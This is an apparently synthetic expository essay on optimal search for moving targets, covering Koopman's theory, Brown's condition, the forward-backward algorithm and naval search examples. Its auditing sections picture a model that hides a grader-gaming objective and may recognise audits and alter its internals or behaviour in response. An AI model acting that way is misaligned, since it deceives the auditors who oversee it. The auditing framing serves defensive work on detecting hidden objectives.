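# Optimal search for moving targets, and whether it can guide audits of AI models across training checkpoints

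## The search problem and the auditing question

Search theory is the study of how to use limited resources to find an object whose position is uncertain. It began in 1942, when a US Navy group took up the subject in response to German submarines in the Atlantic. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined the group a year later and gave the theory its basic probabilistic foundation. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), a report for the US Coast Guard, recounts this history. Koopman's 1946 report was secret at first, and he completed a public account, *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957), in the following decade. People have since used the theory to look for submarines, wrecks, a lost hydrogen bomb and sailors in trouble.

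Suppose someone is adrift in a life raft. The Coast Guard knows roughly where the boat went down and has one aircraft with ten flight hours, which is not enough to cover the whole area well. Where should the crew fly, and for how long in each place?

### Dividing the hours

We first assume that the raft does not drift. The planner divides the sea into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing the target (whatever the searcher wants to find). Stone, in *Optimal Bayesian Search for Moving Targets*, names two further ingredients. The first is a limited amount of search effort, here flight hours. The second is a detection function, which gives the probability that a given effort in a cell will find the target if it is there. The problem is to divide the effort among the cells to maximize the overall probability of detection.

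The usual detection function is exponential:

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−w × effort)

The rate w is the sensitivity of the search. It can differ from cell to cell, since a raft is harder to see in rough water than in calm water. Frost and Stone calculate it as the width of the strip that the aircraft effectively sweeps, times the aircraft's speed, divided by the area of the cell. An aircraft that sweeps a strip one nautical mile wide at 100 knots, over a cell of 500 square nautical miles, has a sensitivity of 0.2 per hour. If the raft is in that cell, the probability of finding it is 18% after one hour, 63% after five hours and 86% after ten.

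The formula assumes that each hour of searching is independent of the others, so a raft missed for six hours has the same 18% chance of being found in the seventh as it had in the first. This fits a crew whose tracks cross at random, and Frost and Stone note that the formula typically gives a lower bound for a systematic search that spreads its effort evenly. The assumption fits badly when all the misses have the same cause. If the raft is the colour of the water, for example, six failed hours are a reason to expect little from the seventh. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses and plainly defective for others.

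The best plan for a stationary target follows from a marginal rule. If a cell has probability p and the crew has already spent z hours there, the next small slice of effort adds to the probability of detection at the rate

p × w × exp(−w × z)

The optimal allocation makes this marginal gain equal in every cell the crew searches, and no higher in any cell it leaves out. If the gains were unequal, the planner could do better by shifting a few minutes from a cell with a low gain to one with a high gain. The rule holds only if every cell has diminishing returns and the planner can split effort finely and place it anywhere, with no time lost in transit. Frost and Stone credit Koopman with the exponential case and de Guenin with the extension to any detection function with diminishing returns. In a 1958 paper also called *The Theory of Search*, Charnes and Cooper treated allocation among separate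 cells with different sensitivities as a convex optimisation problem.

If there are two cells, the raft might be in the west cell with probability 0.8 and in the east cell with probability 0.2, with a sensitivity of 0.2 per hour in both. At the start, an hour in the west adds four times as much to the probability of detection as an hour in the east, so the crew begins in the west. It stays there until the marginal gain has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, which takes about 6.9 hours. The marginal gains in the two cells are then equal, so the crew splits the remaining 3.1 of its 10 hours evenly. In total, it spends 8.47 hours in the west and 1.53 in the east, and the probability of detection is 70.6%.

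Ten hours in the west alone would give 69.2%, and five hours in each cell 63.2%. Dividing the hours 8 to 2, in proportion to the probabilities, gives 70.4%, which is hardly worse than the optimum, so the exact optimum is not always much better than a simpler plan. But the calculation also gives the planner an order in which to search, and for a stationary target this order is optimal at every moment. If the aircraft had to turn back after five hours, it would have spent them all in the west, which is the best plan for a five-hour search.

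### After a failed search

If the crew finds nothing in the ten hours, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by multiplying each cell's old probability by the chance that the search would have missed a target there, exp(−w × z), then rescaling the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, the results are 0.8 × 0.184 = 0.147 for the west and 0.2 × 0.736 = 0.147 for the east, so the raft is now equally likely to be in either cell.

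The tie occurs because an optimal search equalizes the marginal gains, which means equalizing the probabilities when sensitivity is the same everywhere. Frost and Stone show this for a bell-shaped distribution over open sea: after an optimal search has failed, the peak has become flat, and more searching makes the flat top lower and wider. Where sensitivities differ, the search equalizes the product of probability and sensitivity, so a cell where detection is hard keeps a higher probability of holding the target.

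A failed search is evidence that the target is somewhere else, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence. The Navy relied on this in its 1968 search for the wreck of the submarine *Scorpion*. Analysts went to the scene to revise the probability map as the search went on, and the wreck turned up within 260 yards of the map's most probable cell.

### Letting the target move

Unlike a wreck, a raft drifts, so the map from the first search is out of date by the time a second aircraft arrives. To update the map, the planner needs a motion law, which is a probability rule for how the target changes position from one period to the next.

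The simplest useful motion law is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next cell depend only on the present cell and not on the route by which the target reached it. Say that a raft in the west cell crosses to the east during one period with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays, and that a raft in the east crosses back with probability 0.1. After the failed search the belief was 0.5 and 0.5. One period later the probability of the west is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, and that of the east is 0.60. In general:

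new probability of cell j = sum over all cells i of (probability of i after the failed search) × (probability of moving from i to j)

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same order in a version of the problem where the searcher picks a cell, or a group of cells, to look in each period. The searcher first corrects the belief for the failed look, then moves it forward. Drift alone would have left the raft in the west with probability 0.58, but the failed search makes the east more likely.

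A single Markov chain is often a poor model of a vessel under power, because it predicts movement from the vessel's present cell alone. Its position over the next six hours depends mainly on where the skipper is heading, which the present cell does little to reveal. In *Numerical Optimization of Search for a Moving Target*, a report for the US Navy, Stone, Brown and colleagues (1978) address this by combining several chains, each representing a scenario, with weights that add up to one. In one of their examples, the target starts north-west of an obstruction and either heads south past it or goes around it to the north and east. The probability that the target is in a given cell at a given time is the weighted average of the probabilities under each scenario. If a search along the southern route fails, the weight on that scenario falls, so the searcher learns something about the target's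 plans as well as its position.

Simulation is the most flexible option. A computer draws thousands of possible paths from the planner's model of wind, current and behaviour, and gives each path a weight. A path with its weight is called a particle. The paths need not follow a Markov chain, and the target need not jump between cells. After a failed search, the computer multiplies each particle's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a target on that path, then rescales the weights. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) describes a Coast Guard simulator that works this way.

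Their particles also have a type, because a person in the water drifts differently from a raft and is much harder to see. Suppose the two types start with equal weight, and a search over the right area would find a raft with probability 0.8 but a person with probability 0.3. If the search fails, the remaining weights are 0.10 for a raft and 0.35 for a person, so the probability that the target is a person rises from 50% to 78%.

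Stone, Brown and colleagues point out that simulation takes longer to compute, and that the resulting plan is in effect optimal for the sampled paths rather than for the motion itself. Where a mixture of chains describes the motion well, they expect it to be faster and more accurate than simulation.

All of these motion laws fit into one formula. Take any path that the target might follow, and add up sensitivity times effort for each cell on the path, at the time when the target is in it. The search misses a target on that path with probability exp(−total). Averaging over the paths gives

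probability of detection = 1 − E[exp(−Σ w(X_t, t) × z(X_t, t))]

where X_t is the target's cell at time t, z(X_t, t) is the effort that the plan puts there at that time, and E is the average over possible paths. Stone, Brown and colleagues fix the effort available in each period, so hours that go unused on Monday do not carry over to Tuesday. They also assume that detection in one period is independent of detection in any other.

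Searching for a moving target is harder than searching for a stationary one, because effort spent in one period changes the value of effort in the others. For a long time, most planners avoided this difficulty by treating the target as stationary for a while, searching, updating the map for the target's movement, and repeating. This method ignores later searches. Scott Brown's *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space* (1980) accounts for them by conditioning each period's allocation on failure in every other period, including future ones. The stationary solution is still useful, and *Search for a Stationary Target* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) notes that many algorithms for moving targets depend on it.

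### The auditor's version

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

When a checkpoint processes a piece of text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Some patterns in activations, called features, track concepts that a person would recognise, such as whether a text is in French or whether a statement is false. A feature is often a direction, and the further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To detect a feature, researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a label from the activation alone. They train it on activations from examples with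 known labels, such as true and false statements.

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. For example, a model might learn during training to produce whatever an automatic grader scores highly, whether or not the answer is right, while describing itself as simply trying to help. An audit is an organised attempt to find such an objective. Auditors can question the model, test it in situations designed to expose the objective, or use probes and similar tools on its activations. These methods take staff time and computing power, and there are far more layers, features and checkpoints than anyone can examine closely.

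An auditor looking for a hidden objective does not know where it is in the model and cannot look everywhere. The model's internals also change during training, so it may encode the same objective differently, or in another layer, at the next checkpoint. The auditor might be able to treat the objective's location as a moving target and use the mathematics of search to decide which parts of which checkpoints to examine. No published work seems to do this.

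In an audit, the search problem's cells become regions of the model's internals, flight hours become auditing compute, and periods become checkpoints. This mapping may not be meaningful, because it is not obvious that an objective has a position independent of the search, as a raft does. An auditor would also have to estimate the motion law of a representation under training from other models or earlier runs, whereas oceanographers can measure currents.

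The exponential detection function is also harder to justify for audits. Applying the same probe twice to the same activation gives the same result, so the second pass adds nothing. Additional effort would have to mean new inputs or new probes, and even these could all fail for the same reason. Probes can also raise false alarms, whereas in Krishnamurthy's version of the problem, searching the wrong cell never produces a report that the target is there. An auditor would therefore spend part of the budget checking finds that turn out to be harmless.

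An auditor can reopen last month's checkpoint as long as someone has kept the file. This is an advantage over a search at sea, where nobody can go back and search the water as it was yesterday.

The difference that should worry the auditor most is that a model may respond to the search. Frost and Stone separate one-sided searches, where the target does not respond to the searcher, from two-sided ones, where it does. Searches for a drifting raft and for a submarine whose crew doesn't know it is being hunted are both one-sided. Once the crew knows, the problem becomes a game between two players, and a fixed motion law no longer describes the submarine's movement. Searching for a hidden objective that only training moves would be one-sided. If the model could recognise an audit and alter its internals or behaviour in response, the search would be two-sided.

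## Brown's condition and the forward-backward algorithm

Before 1976, planners could compute an optimal search for a moving target in only two special cases. In one, the target moves between two cells. Iida and Hozaki (1988), in *The Optimal Search Plan for a Moving Target Minimizing the Expected Risk*, trace this case to a 1970 paper by Pollock, who modelled the movement as a Markov chain and let the searcher choose where to look next. Pollock found the plan with the best chance of detection in a given number of looks and the plan that needs the fewest looks on average. Dobbie later studied a two-cell version in continuous time.

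The other case was conditionally deterministic motion, where the target's starting conditions are random and determine the rest of its path. For example, a boat might leave a known point at sea and hold an unknown course at an unknown speed. Iida and Hozaki work through a version in which the boat is equally likely to be anywhere inside a circle that grows with time. The optimal plan spreads the available effort evenly over the circle at every moment. Every possible path then receives the same total effort, so a failed search never makes one path more likely than another.

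Stone, Brown and colleagues thought that a handful of cells was too few for most naval operations, and that most naval targets did not move in the special deterministic way the mathematics required. In a 2017 article for INFORMS, an operations research society, Stone recalled that when he published his textbook on search, the available results applied mostly to stationary targets.

Mathematicians had some results for harder motions. In 1972 Hellman found conditions that an optimal plan must satisfy when the target diffuses at random, and Saretsalo did the same for a wide class of Markov processes. A planner could use these conditions to reject a bad plan, but they did not necessarily provide a practical way to compute a good one.

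### Failure in every other period

Scott Brown, of the consulting firm Daniel H. Wagner, Associates, found a condition that planners could use in their calculations.

Suppose the target starts in cell A with probability 0.4 or in cell B with probability 0.6. After the first period, a target in A moves where it can't be detected, while a target in B stays. The searcher has one unit of effort in each of two periods, and the sensitivity is 1 in both cells.

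In the second period, the whole unit should go to B. For the first period, a myopic planner applies the marginal rule for a stationary target and puts 0.297 of the unit on A and 0.703 on B. This gives a 40.6% chance of detection in the first period, the highest possible, but it is a poor plan over two periods. A target in A can be found only in the first period, while a target in B will face another full unit of effort in the second, so some of the first search's detections there would have happened in the second period anyway.

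Brown's condition takes this into account. In *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space*, he proves that a plan maximizes the probability of detection by the end of the last period if and only if its allocation for each period is the best way to search for a stationary target with a certain probability distribution. That distribution is the probability of the moving target being in each place during that period, given that the searches in all the other periods fail, including the later ones.

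The aim is to find the target by the end of the last period, so a search today makes a difference only if all the other searches would miss. The planner should therefore judge today's search by how well it does in those cases. This means conditioning on the failure of later searches without predicting that they will fail.

### The derivation

We can derive the condition by splitting each possible history of the target at one period, t. Write φ(j, t) for the effort that the plan puts in cell j in period t, and w_j for the sensitivity there. Let f_t(j) be the probability that the target reaches cell j in period t without having been detected in an earlier period. For a Markov chain, the planner computes it forwards:

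f_1(j) = probability that the target starts in cell j

f_t(j) = sum over all cells i of f_{t−1}(i) × exp(−w_i φ(i, t−1)) × (probability of moving from i to j)

Next, let b_t(j) be the probability that a target in cell j in period t escapes detection in all later periods. The planner computes this backwards from the last period, T:

b_T(j) = 1

b_t(j) = sum over all cells k of (probability of moving from j to k) × exp(−w_k φ(k, t+1)) × b_{t+1}(k)

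The search fails altogether if the target reaches some cell j undetected, survives the search there in period t, and escapes afterwards. In a Markov chain the past and the future are independent once we know the present cell, so these probabilities multiply:

probability of failure = sum over all cells j of f_t(j) × exp(−w_j φ(j, t)) × b_t(j)

This equation holds for every t. Its right-hand side has the same form as the probability of failing to find a stationary target, with f_t(j) × b_t(j) in place of the probability that the target is in cell j. These products add up to less than one, but the planner does not need to normalize them, because scaling them all by the same factor does not change the best allocation.

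An optimal plan must satisfy the condition. Neither f_t nor b_t depends on the effort in period t, so if another allocation in that period were better against the weights f_t(j) × b_t(j), the planner could switch to it without changing any other period. This would lower the probability of failure, so the original plan could not have been optimal.

Satisfying the condition is also enough, though this is less obvious. In many optimisation problems, a planner who cannot gain by changing any single period might still gain by changing several at once. That cannot happen here, because the overall probability of failure is a convex function of the plan. As before, the probability of missing a target on any one path is exp(−total), which is convex in the plan, and an average of convex functions is convex.

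Any plan that satisfies the condition is optimal. If some other plan were better, then by convexity even a small shift towards it would reduce the probability of failure. For a small enough shift, that reduction is the sum of the separate gains in each period. But within each period the original plan has already equalized the marginal gains in the cells it searches, and no other cell offers more, so no small shift of effort can gain anything.

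Each assumption behind the result has a job in this proof:

- Effort must be divisible, so that a blend of two plans is also a plan that someone could carry out. Stone, Brown and colleagues considered this reasonable when the searcher moves much faster than the target, as when an aircraft looks for a life raft, but not when one submarine hunts another.
- Looks must be independent, or the chances of being missed in different periods would not multiply along a path.
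- Each period must have its own fixed budget, so that a change in one period takes nothing from the others. If the whole search drew on a single budget, the marginal gains would have to be equal across periods as well.
- The target must not react. If it did, a new allocation in period t could change how the target moves, and with it f and b, so the swap might do harm elsewhere.

The planner also has to know the motion law. The theorem guarantees the best plan for the law the planner assumes, even if the target moves differently.

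### Pass by pass

The condition does not give the optimal plan directly, because the weights for each period depend on the allocations in all the other periods. The forward-backward algorithm therefore starts with a plan and improves it one period at a time.

At each step it has to solve a stationary problem. For an exponential detection function, the marginal rule gives the answer almost in closed form:

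φ(j, t) = ln(w_j × f_t(j) × b_t(j) / λ) / w_j, or zero where this is negative

The number λ is the marginal gain that all the searched cells end up sharing. It is too low if the allocations add up to more than the period's budget, and too high if they add up to less. A computer can find the right value quickly by trial and error.

The algorithm usually starts from an empty plan. With no search effort in later periods, a target is certain to escape detection in them, so every b_t(j) equals 1. The first pass works forwards through the periods, and each allocation takes account only of earlier failures, which produces the myopic plan.

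The second pass starts by computing b backwards from the last period, using the myopic plan's allocations. It then returns to period 1, multiplies f by b, and reallocates the effort. It uses the new allocation to compute f for period 2, reallocates the effort there, and continues in the same way to the last period. The values of b stay correct because each one depends only on allocations in later periods, which the pass has not changed yet, so each pass needs only one backward and one forward sweep. The algorithm repeats these passes until the probability of detection rises by no more than some small amount.

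In the example with cells A and B, the first pass puts 0.297 on A and 0.703 on B, then a full unit on B in the second period. The probability of failure is

0.4 × exp(−0.297) + 0.6 × exp(−1.703) = 0.297 + 0.109 = 0.406

so the plan finds the target with probability 0.594. For the second pass, a target in A faces no later search, so b_1(A) = 1. A target in B faces one unit, so b_1(B) = exp(−1) = 0.368. The weights for the first period become 0.4 for A and 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221 for B. Although B started as the likelier cell, it now has little more than half the weight of A. The best allocation against these weights puts 0.797 on A and 0.203 on B. In the second period B is still the only place worth searching, and the probability of failure is

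0.4 × exp(−0.797) + 0.6 × exp(−1.203) = 0.180 + 0.180 = 0.360

The probability of detection has risen to 0.640. A third pass would change nothing, because the second period's allocation and the first period's weights are the same as before.

We can check the answer without the algorithm. If the searcher puts x on A in the first period, the probability of failure is 0.4 × exp(−x) + 0.6 × exp(−(2 − x)). This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at x = 1 + ½ ln(2/3) ≈ 0.797. The better plan has a 33.0% chance of finding the target in the first period, against 40.6% for the myopic plan, so it is the wrong plan if the second search might be cancelled.

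Most problems take more than two passes to converge. In the two-cell example from the previous section, the drifting raft starts in the west with probability 0.8. If a second aircraft adds another ten hours of search in the next period, the myopic plan searches the west for 8.47 hours in the first period and 3.99 in the second, and finds the raft with probability 89.39%. The second pass changes the western hours to 9.09 and 3.59, which raises the probability to 89.51%. Further passes bring the hours towards 9.52 and 3.31 and the probability towards 89.53%. The first-period allocation shifts by about an hour in total, but the probability barely rises, because near the optimum an hour of search adds almost as much to it in one cell as in the other.

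### Does it always converge, and how quickly?

No pass can lower the probability of detection, because each step replaces one period's allocation with the best one given the rest of the plan, and the old allocation is always among the options. Since the probability also cannot exceed one, it converges to a limit.

This alone does not show that the limit is the optimum. Stone, Brown and colleagues complete the proof by considering a plan that the passes approach. If reallocating the effort in any period of that plan could raise the probability of detection, later passes would eventually exceed the limit, which is impossible. Each period's allocation is therefore optimal for its stationary problem. With an exponential detection function, that problem has only one solution, so reallocating would leave the plan unchanged. The plan satisfies Brown's condition in every period, so it is optimal.

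In practice the planner stops after a few passes and wants to know how much the plan could still improve. For each period, the planner can multiply the budget by the largest marginal gain in any cell, then subtract the sum, over all cells, of the effort in each cell times the marginal gain there. By convexity, the total of these differences over all periods is at least as large as the gap between the plan and the optimum. Iida and Hozaki derive a bound of this kind for a related problem.

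For the myopic plan in the A and B example, the marginal gains in the first period are 0.297 in A and 0.109 in B. The bound is 0.132, so no plan can do better than 0.594 + 0.132 = 0.726. The true optimum is well below that, so the bound is loose here. After the second pass, the marginal gains in the two cells are equal and the bound is zero, so the planner knows the plan is optimal without running another pass.

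Each pass takes modest computation. Suppose there are 1,000 cells and 24 periods, and the target can reach 25 cells from each cell in one period. The two recursions take about 1.2 million multiplications, and the algorithm also solves 24 stationary problems. The recursions don't enumerate the target's possible paths, of which there are more than 10^35. If the target can move from any cell to any other in one period, the computation grows with the square of the number of cells.

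Stone, Brown and colleagues ran the method in 1978 on a Prime 400 minicomputer. In all three of their examples with Markov motion, two passes were enough to calculate the probability of detection after eight hours correctly to three decimal places.

For a mixture of scenarios, the planner must compute f and b separately for each scenario, multiply them within it, and then average the products using the scenario weights. Averaging f and b before multiplying would include targets that start the search heading south and end it as if they had been heading east all along.

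### When the motion is a set of paths

The recursions rely on the Markov property, which simulated paths may not have. Stone devised a version of the algorithm that works on the paths directly. For each path, it stores the probability that the target follows that path and the whole current plan misses the target.

To reallocate the effort in period t, the computer first removes that period's search from each particle's number by dividing the number by exp(−w_j φ(j, t)), where j is the particle's cell in period t. It then adds up the numbers of the particles in each cell. Each total is the weight that f and b would have supplied, which is the probability that the target is in that cell and that every other period's search misses it. The computer solves the stationary problem for these weights, multiplies each particle's number by the new chance of being missed, and moves on to the next period.

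The grid restricts only where the searcher puts effort, not how the target moves. The computation per pass grows with the number of particles times the number of periods.

The drawback is sampling error. Stone, Brown and colleagues used 10,000 paths in their examples and still found considerable random variation in the maps of the target's position. They suggested smoothing the maps to reduce it.

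### Other detection functions

Brown's result applies to discrete cells and time periods, with an exponential detection function. Stone (1979), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Search Plans for Moving Targets*, extended it to continuous space and time and to other detection functions, with almost no restriction on how the target moves. Hellman's and Saretsalo's earlier necessary conditions are special cases of this result, and Stone showed that they are also sufficient.

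In his version, the probability of detection depends on the total effort that accumulates along the target's path. Call the detection function d, so that a path with total effort z leads to detection with probability d(z), and let d′ be its slope. The function must have diminishing returns. If sensitivity is the same everywhere, the marginal gain from effort in cell j in period t is

(probability that the target is in j at t) × E[d′(total effort on the path), given that the target is in j at t]

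where E is the average over all paths through that cell at that time. A plan is optimal if and only if, in each period, this gain is the same in every cell searched and no higher in any other cell.

For the exponential detection function, the slope d′(z) is exp(−z), which is also the probability that the search misses the target. The marginal gain therefore splits into a factor for period t and a factor for failure in all the other periods, so the problem reduces to a series of stationary searches. With another detection function, the marginal gains still have to be equal, but the weights are no longer probabilities of failure.

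The non-exponential case also takes more computation. In the exponential case, the computer can pool all the particles in a cell into a single weight. Otherwise it has to track how much effort each particle has accumulated, because another hour of search is worth more on a path that has received little effort. Stone, Brown and colleagues outlined an algorithm for this case in 1978 but had not programmed or tested it.

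The extension covers cases like the raft that may be the colour of the water. Say that the chance of this is ½, and that the colour cuts the sensitivity from 1 to 0.1. The detection function is then an average of two exponentials:

d(z) = ½ × (1 − exp(−z)) + ½ × (1 − exp(−0.1z))

Looks in different periods are then not independent, but Stone's condition still applies because the function has diminishing returns and depends only on total effort. Alternatively, the planner can treat the two colours as two types of target and give each its own particles, so that looks are again independent for a given colour.

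*Optimal Survivor Search with Multiple States* takes the second approach further by letting the target change its state as well as its position during the search. For example, a person might start in a boat and end up in the water. Each state may have its own motion and sensitivity. The paper extends both Brown's and Stone's algorithms to such targets, and treats finding someone while they are still alive as a special case.

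Brown's condition is not sufficient for every detection function with diminishing returns. According to Stone, Brown and colleagues, Washburn showed that the condition is still necessary but not sufficient when looks in different periods are independent but the detection function within a period is not exponential. For example, suppose a stationary target is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and the searcher has one unit of effort in each of two periods. Spending x units in the right cell during a period finds the target with probability 2x − x² for x up to 1, so half a unit finds it with probability ¾ and a full unit finds it for certain.

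Suppose the searcher splits the effort evenly between the two cells in both periods. Given failure in the other period, the two cells are equally likely, and an even split is the best way to search them, so the plan satisfies Brown's condition. It finds the target with probability 15/16. But the searcher would be certain to find the target by spending the whole first unit on one cell and the whole second unit on the other. Changing the even split in only one period lowers the probability of finding the target, so an algorithm that improves one period at a time would stay with the even split if it reached it. In Stone's version of the problem, the even split is also certain to succeed, because two half-units on the same cell add up to a full unit.

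### Other objectives

In *Search for a Moving Target*, Washburn (1983) gave the method its usual name, the Forward And Backward (FAB) algorithm, and extended it to a wider range of objectives for targets that move as Markov chains. *Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Space and Time* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) presents Brown's procedure as the special case of FAB in which each step is a search for a stationary target.

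Brown may not have been the first to compute plans this way. Iida and Hozaki write that Iida had already used essentially the same algorithm for a numerical example in a paper about a target that follows one of a known set of paths. Iida is not a neutral source on this, but the claim is plausible because the calculation for a known set of paths is close to the particle version.

A different objective can change the search plan. In Iida and Hozaki's own problem, the searcher pays for effort, earns a reward for finding the target, and does not have to use the whole budget. In their example, the target is equally likely to start in any of five cells in a row. In each period it either stays put or moves one cell to the right, with equal probability, until it reaches the fifth cell, where it remains. The searcher can use up to 1.5 units of effort per period at a cost of 5 per unit, and the reward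 is 100.

With ten periods available, waiting is attractive because the target is drifting towards a place where it will be easy to find. The optimal plan allocates 0.415 units to the leftmost cell in the first period, followed by no search for three periods and then small amounts in the fifth cell. It uses the full budget only in the last three periods.

The early search is meant to catch targets that the later searches would miss. A target that starts in the leftmost cell has a 25% chance of not reaching the fifth cell by the end, which is higher than for any other starting point. The searcher knows exactly where such a target would be only in the first period. If the deadline is three periods away instead of ten, there is no time to wait, so the optimal plan uses the full budget in every period.

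## When planning ahead pays, and when the searcher's movement is limited

The forward-backward algorithm computes the horizon-optimal plan, which has the best chance of finding the target by a fixed deadline. The algorithm's first pass alone produces the myopic plan, which needs no deadline. Stone, Brown and colleagues compared the two plans in several naval examples, and in most of them the extra passes made surprisingly little difference.

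### A submarine heading south

In one example, an aircraft searches for a submarine that starts in a square 15 miles across, most likely near the middle. The submarine heads roughly south at 6 to 12 knots and picks a new course and speed every hour. The planner also knows that the submarine will be in a square of the same size 60 miles further south in the eighth hour, perhaps because it has to pass through a strait. The aircraft has 90 units of search effort per hour. Searching a cell three miles across with z units finds the submarine, if it is there, with probability 1 − exp(−z/9).

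The table gives the probability of detection by the end of different hours. The last row is for a simpler plan that spreads each hour's effort evenly over a single rectangle.

| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 4 | Hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.357 | 0.555 | 0.750 | 0.926 |
| Optimal for 2 hours | 0.346 | 0.560 | | |
| Optimal for 4 hours | 0.324 | 0.549 | 0.762 | |
| Optimal for 8 hours | 0.311 | 0.540 | 0.757 | 0.932 |
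| One rectangle an hour | 0.329 | 0.539 | 0.744 | 0.922 |

In the first hour, the myopic plan puts 7.9 units of effort in the central cell, where the submarine is most likely to be, and none in the four corner cells. The eight-hour plan puts 1.5 units in the centre and about 4 in each corner, so it searches around the most likely cells instead of in them. A submarine that starts in the middle will probably stay near the middle of the later maps, where the plan searches heavily. Those later searches are more likely to miss a submarine that starts at the edge, so searching there early adds more to the final result. By the fourth hour, the eight-hour plan also concentrates on the centre.

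Planning ahead raises the final probability of detection by 0.006 but lowers the probability in the first hour by 0.046. The two plans don't reach the same probability of detection until the third hour.

The rectangles do almost as well, which matters because an aircrew can't easily carry out a plan that gives every cell a different amount of effort. The computer centres each rectangle on the average position, aligns it with the map's long axis and chooses only its length and width. If the map has several peaks, the computer also tries rectangles around the two best ones. Rectangles work less well when a submarine flees from a small area in an unknown direction, because its possible positions soon form a ring, which no rectangle fits. In one such example, the rectangles gave a 0.468 probability of detection after five hours, against 0.505 for the optimal plan.

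### The deadline changes the plan

For a stationary target, the best five-hour search is the first half of the best ten-hour search. The table shows that this isn't true for the submarine. The best four-hour plan has a 0.762 probability of finding it by the end of the fourth hour, compared with 0.757 for the best eight-hour plan. Each time the deadline is extended, the optimal plan's probability of detecting the submarine in the first hour falls slightly.

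Suppose the crew flies the best four-hour plan, doesn't find the submarine, and then learns that it has four more hours. The planner can still compute the best way to use those hours, given where the submarine might be now. But an eight-hour plan would have begun with a different search, so the two searches together can't do better than the best eight-hour plan and will usually do slightly worse.

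A searcher can always continue a myopic plan, because the plan does not depend on when the search will end. Stone, Brown and colleagues therefore recommended it for operations wherever its results are close to optimal.

The horizon-optimal and myopic plans can have similar probabilities of detection even when they allocate search effort very differently. In another example, a submarine leaves a roughly known position at 10 knots on a constant but unknown course, and the aircraft arrives in the fourth hour. In the first hour of searching, the horizon-optimal plan puts 51% more effort than the myopic plan into the four central cells. It then favours the eastern side for an hour and compensates in the west over the next two. After four hours of searching, its probability of detection is 0.551, against 0.543 for the myopic plan.

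### When an opportunity is about to close

The largest gap in the Navy report comes from an example with two equally likely scenarios. The submarine starts near a known point and heads either south at 15 to 20 knots or east at 15 knots. Either way, it holds its course and speed until the fifth hour and then chooses again, with a wider range of courses if it is heading south. The aircraft searches with sonobuoys (floating listening devices) during the fourth to seventh hours.

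Because sonar conditions vary, the search is eight times as sensitive in the best region as in the worst. The southern route leads into the worst region, while conditions improve along the eastern route.

When the aircraft arrives, the submarine is easier to detect if it went east, so the myopic plan concentrates on the east for the first two hours. By then the failed searches have made the southern scenario clearly more likely. But a southbound submarine has now reached water where sonar hardly works, so the myopic plan still searches mostly in the east.

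The horizon-optimal plan reverses the order. It concentrates the search in the south for two hours, while the target can still be detected there, and then moves it to the east.

| Probability of detection after | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic plan | 0.235 | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.485 |
| Horizon-optimal plan | 0.116 | 0.256 | 0.506 | 0.577 |

The horizon-optimal plan is half as likely as the myopic plan to detect the submarine in the first hour, but its final probability of detection is 19% higher. Most of the recovery comes in the third hour, when it adds 0.250 to its probability of detection and the myopic plan adds 0.073. By then, an eastbound submarine is in water where sonar works well, and the horizon-optimal plan has spent little effort searching for it.

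An opportunity to detect the target can also close because the target's possible locations spread out. In the first section's example with an obstruction, the southern scenario is less likely, and the possible locations of a target that follows it spread widely after the fourth hour. The myopic plan searches almost only the other scenario throughout. The horizon-optimal plan searches the south before the locations spread, then switches to the other scenario, which raises the probability of detection after eight hours from 0.465 to 0.519.

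In both examples, part of the probability will soon become harder to search, while the rest can be searched just as easily later. Predictable movement alone doesn't make planning ahead useful, as the submarine in the first example shows. An auditor with stored checkpoints would have less reason to hurry, because they could still search them later.

A myopic plan's probability of detecting the target is at least half that of the horizon-optimal plan. Carrying out both plans together, with twice the effort, would find the target at least as often as the horizon-optimal plan alone. In each period, the horizon-optimal plan's effort adds no more to this combined search than the myopic plan gained in that period, because the myopic planner chose the allocation with the largest gain, and effort adds less on top of other effort. Over all periods, it therefore adds at most the myopic plan's own probability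 of detection, so the combined probability is at most twice the myopic plan's. In the sonar example, the myopic plan reached 84% of the optimum.

### Other aims

A planner might care more about finding the target quickly than about finding it by a deadline. The expected length of a search is the sum, over all periods, of the probability that the search is still going when each begins. For a stationary target, one plan can have the highest probability of detection at every moment, and that plan also has the shortest expected search. For a moving target, no such plan may exist, and the two aims can conflict. In the sonar example, if we count each detection at the end of its hour and stop after four hours, the aircraft searches for 2.94 hours on average under the myopic plan and 3.12 hours under the horizon-optimal one.

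Survivor search is a special case of searching for a target that changes state. A detection counts only if the person is still alive, so the planner can set the sensitivity to zero from the time of death on each possible path. Stone, Brown and colleagues outlined an algorithm for survival times that vary with location, but had not yet programmed it.

The chance of survival can considerably change the order of the search. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in cold or warm water, and has a probability of surviving to the second period of 0.2 in the cold and 0.9 in the warm. The searcher has one unit of effort in each of two periods, with a sensitivity of 1. The best plan puts 0.92 of the first unit in the cold water and all of the second in the warm, and has a 60% chance of finding the person alive. A myopic planner who ignored survival would split both units evenly and have a 52% chance.

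In whereabouts search, a searcher who hasn't found the target by the deadline guesses which cell it is in, and the search also succeeds if the guess is right. *Optimal Whereabouts Search for a Moving Target* shows that this problem is equivalent to a finite number of ordinary detection problems, which extends Kadane's 1971 result for stationary targets.

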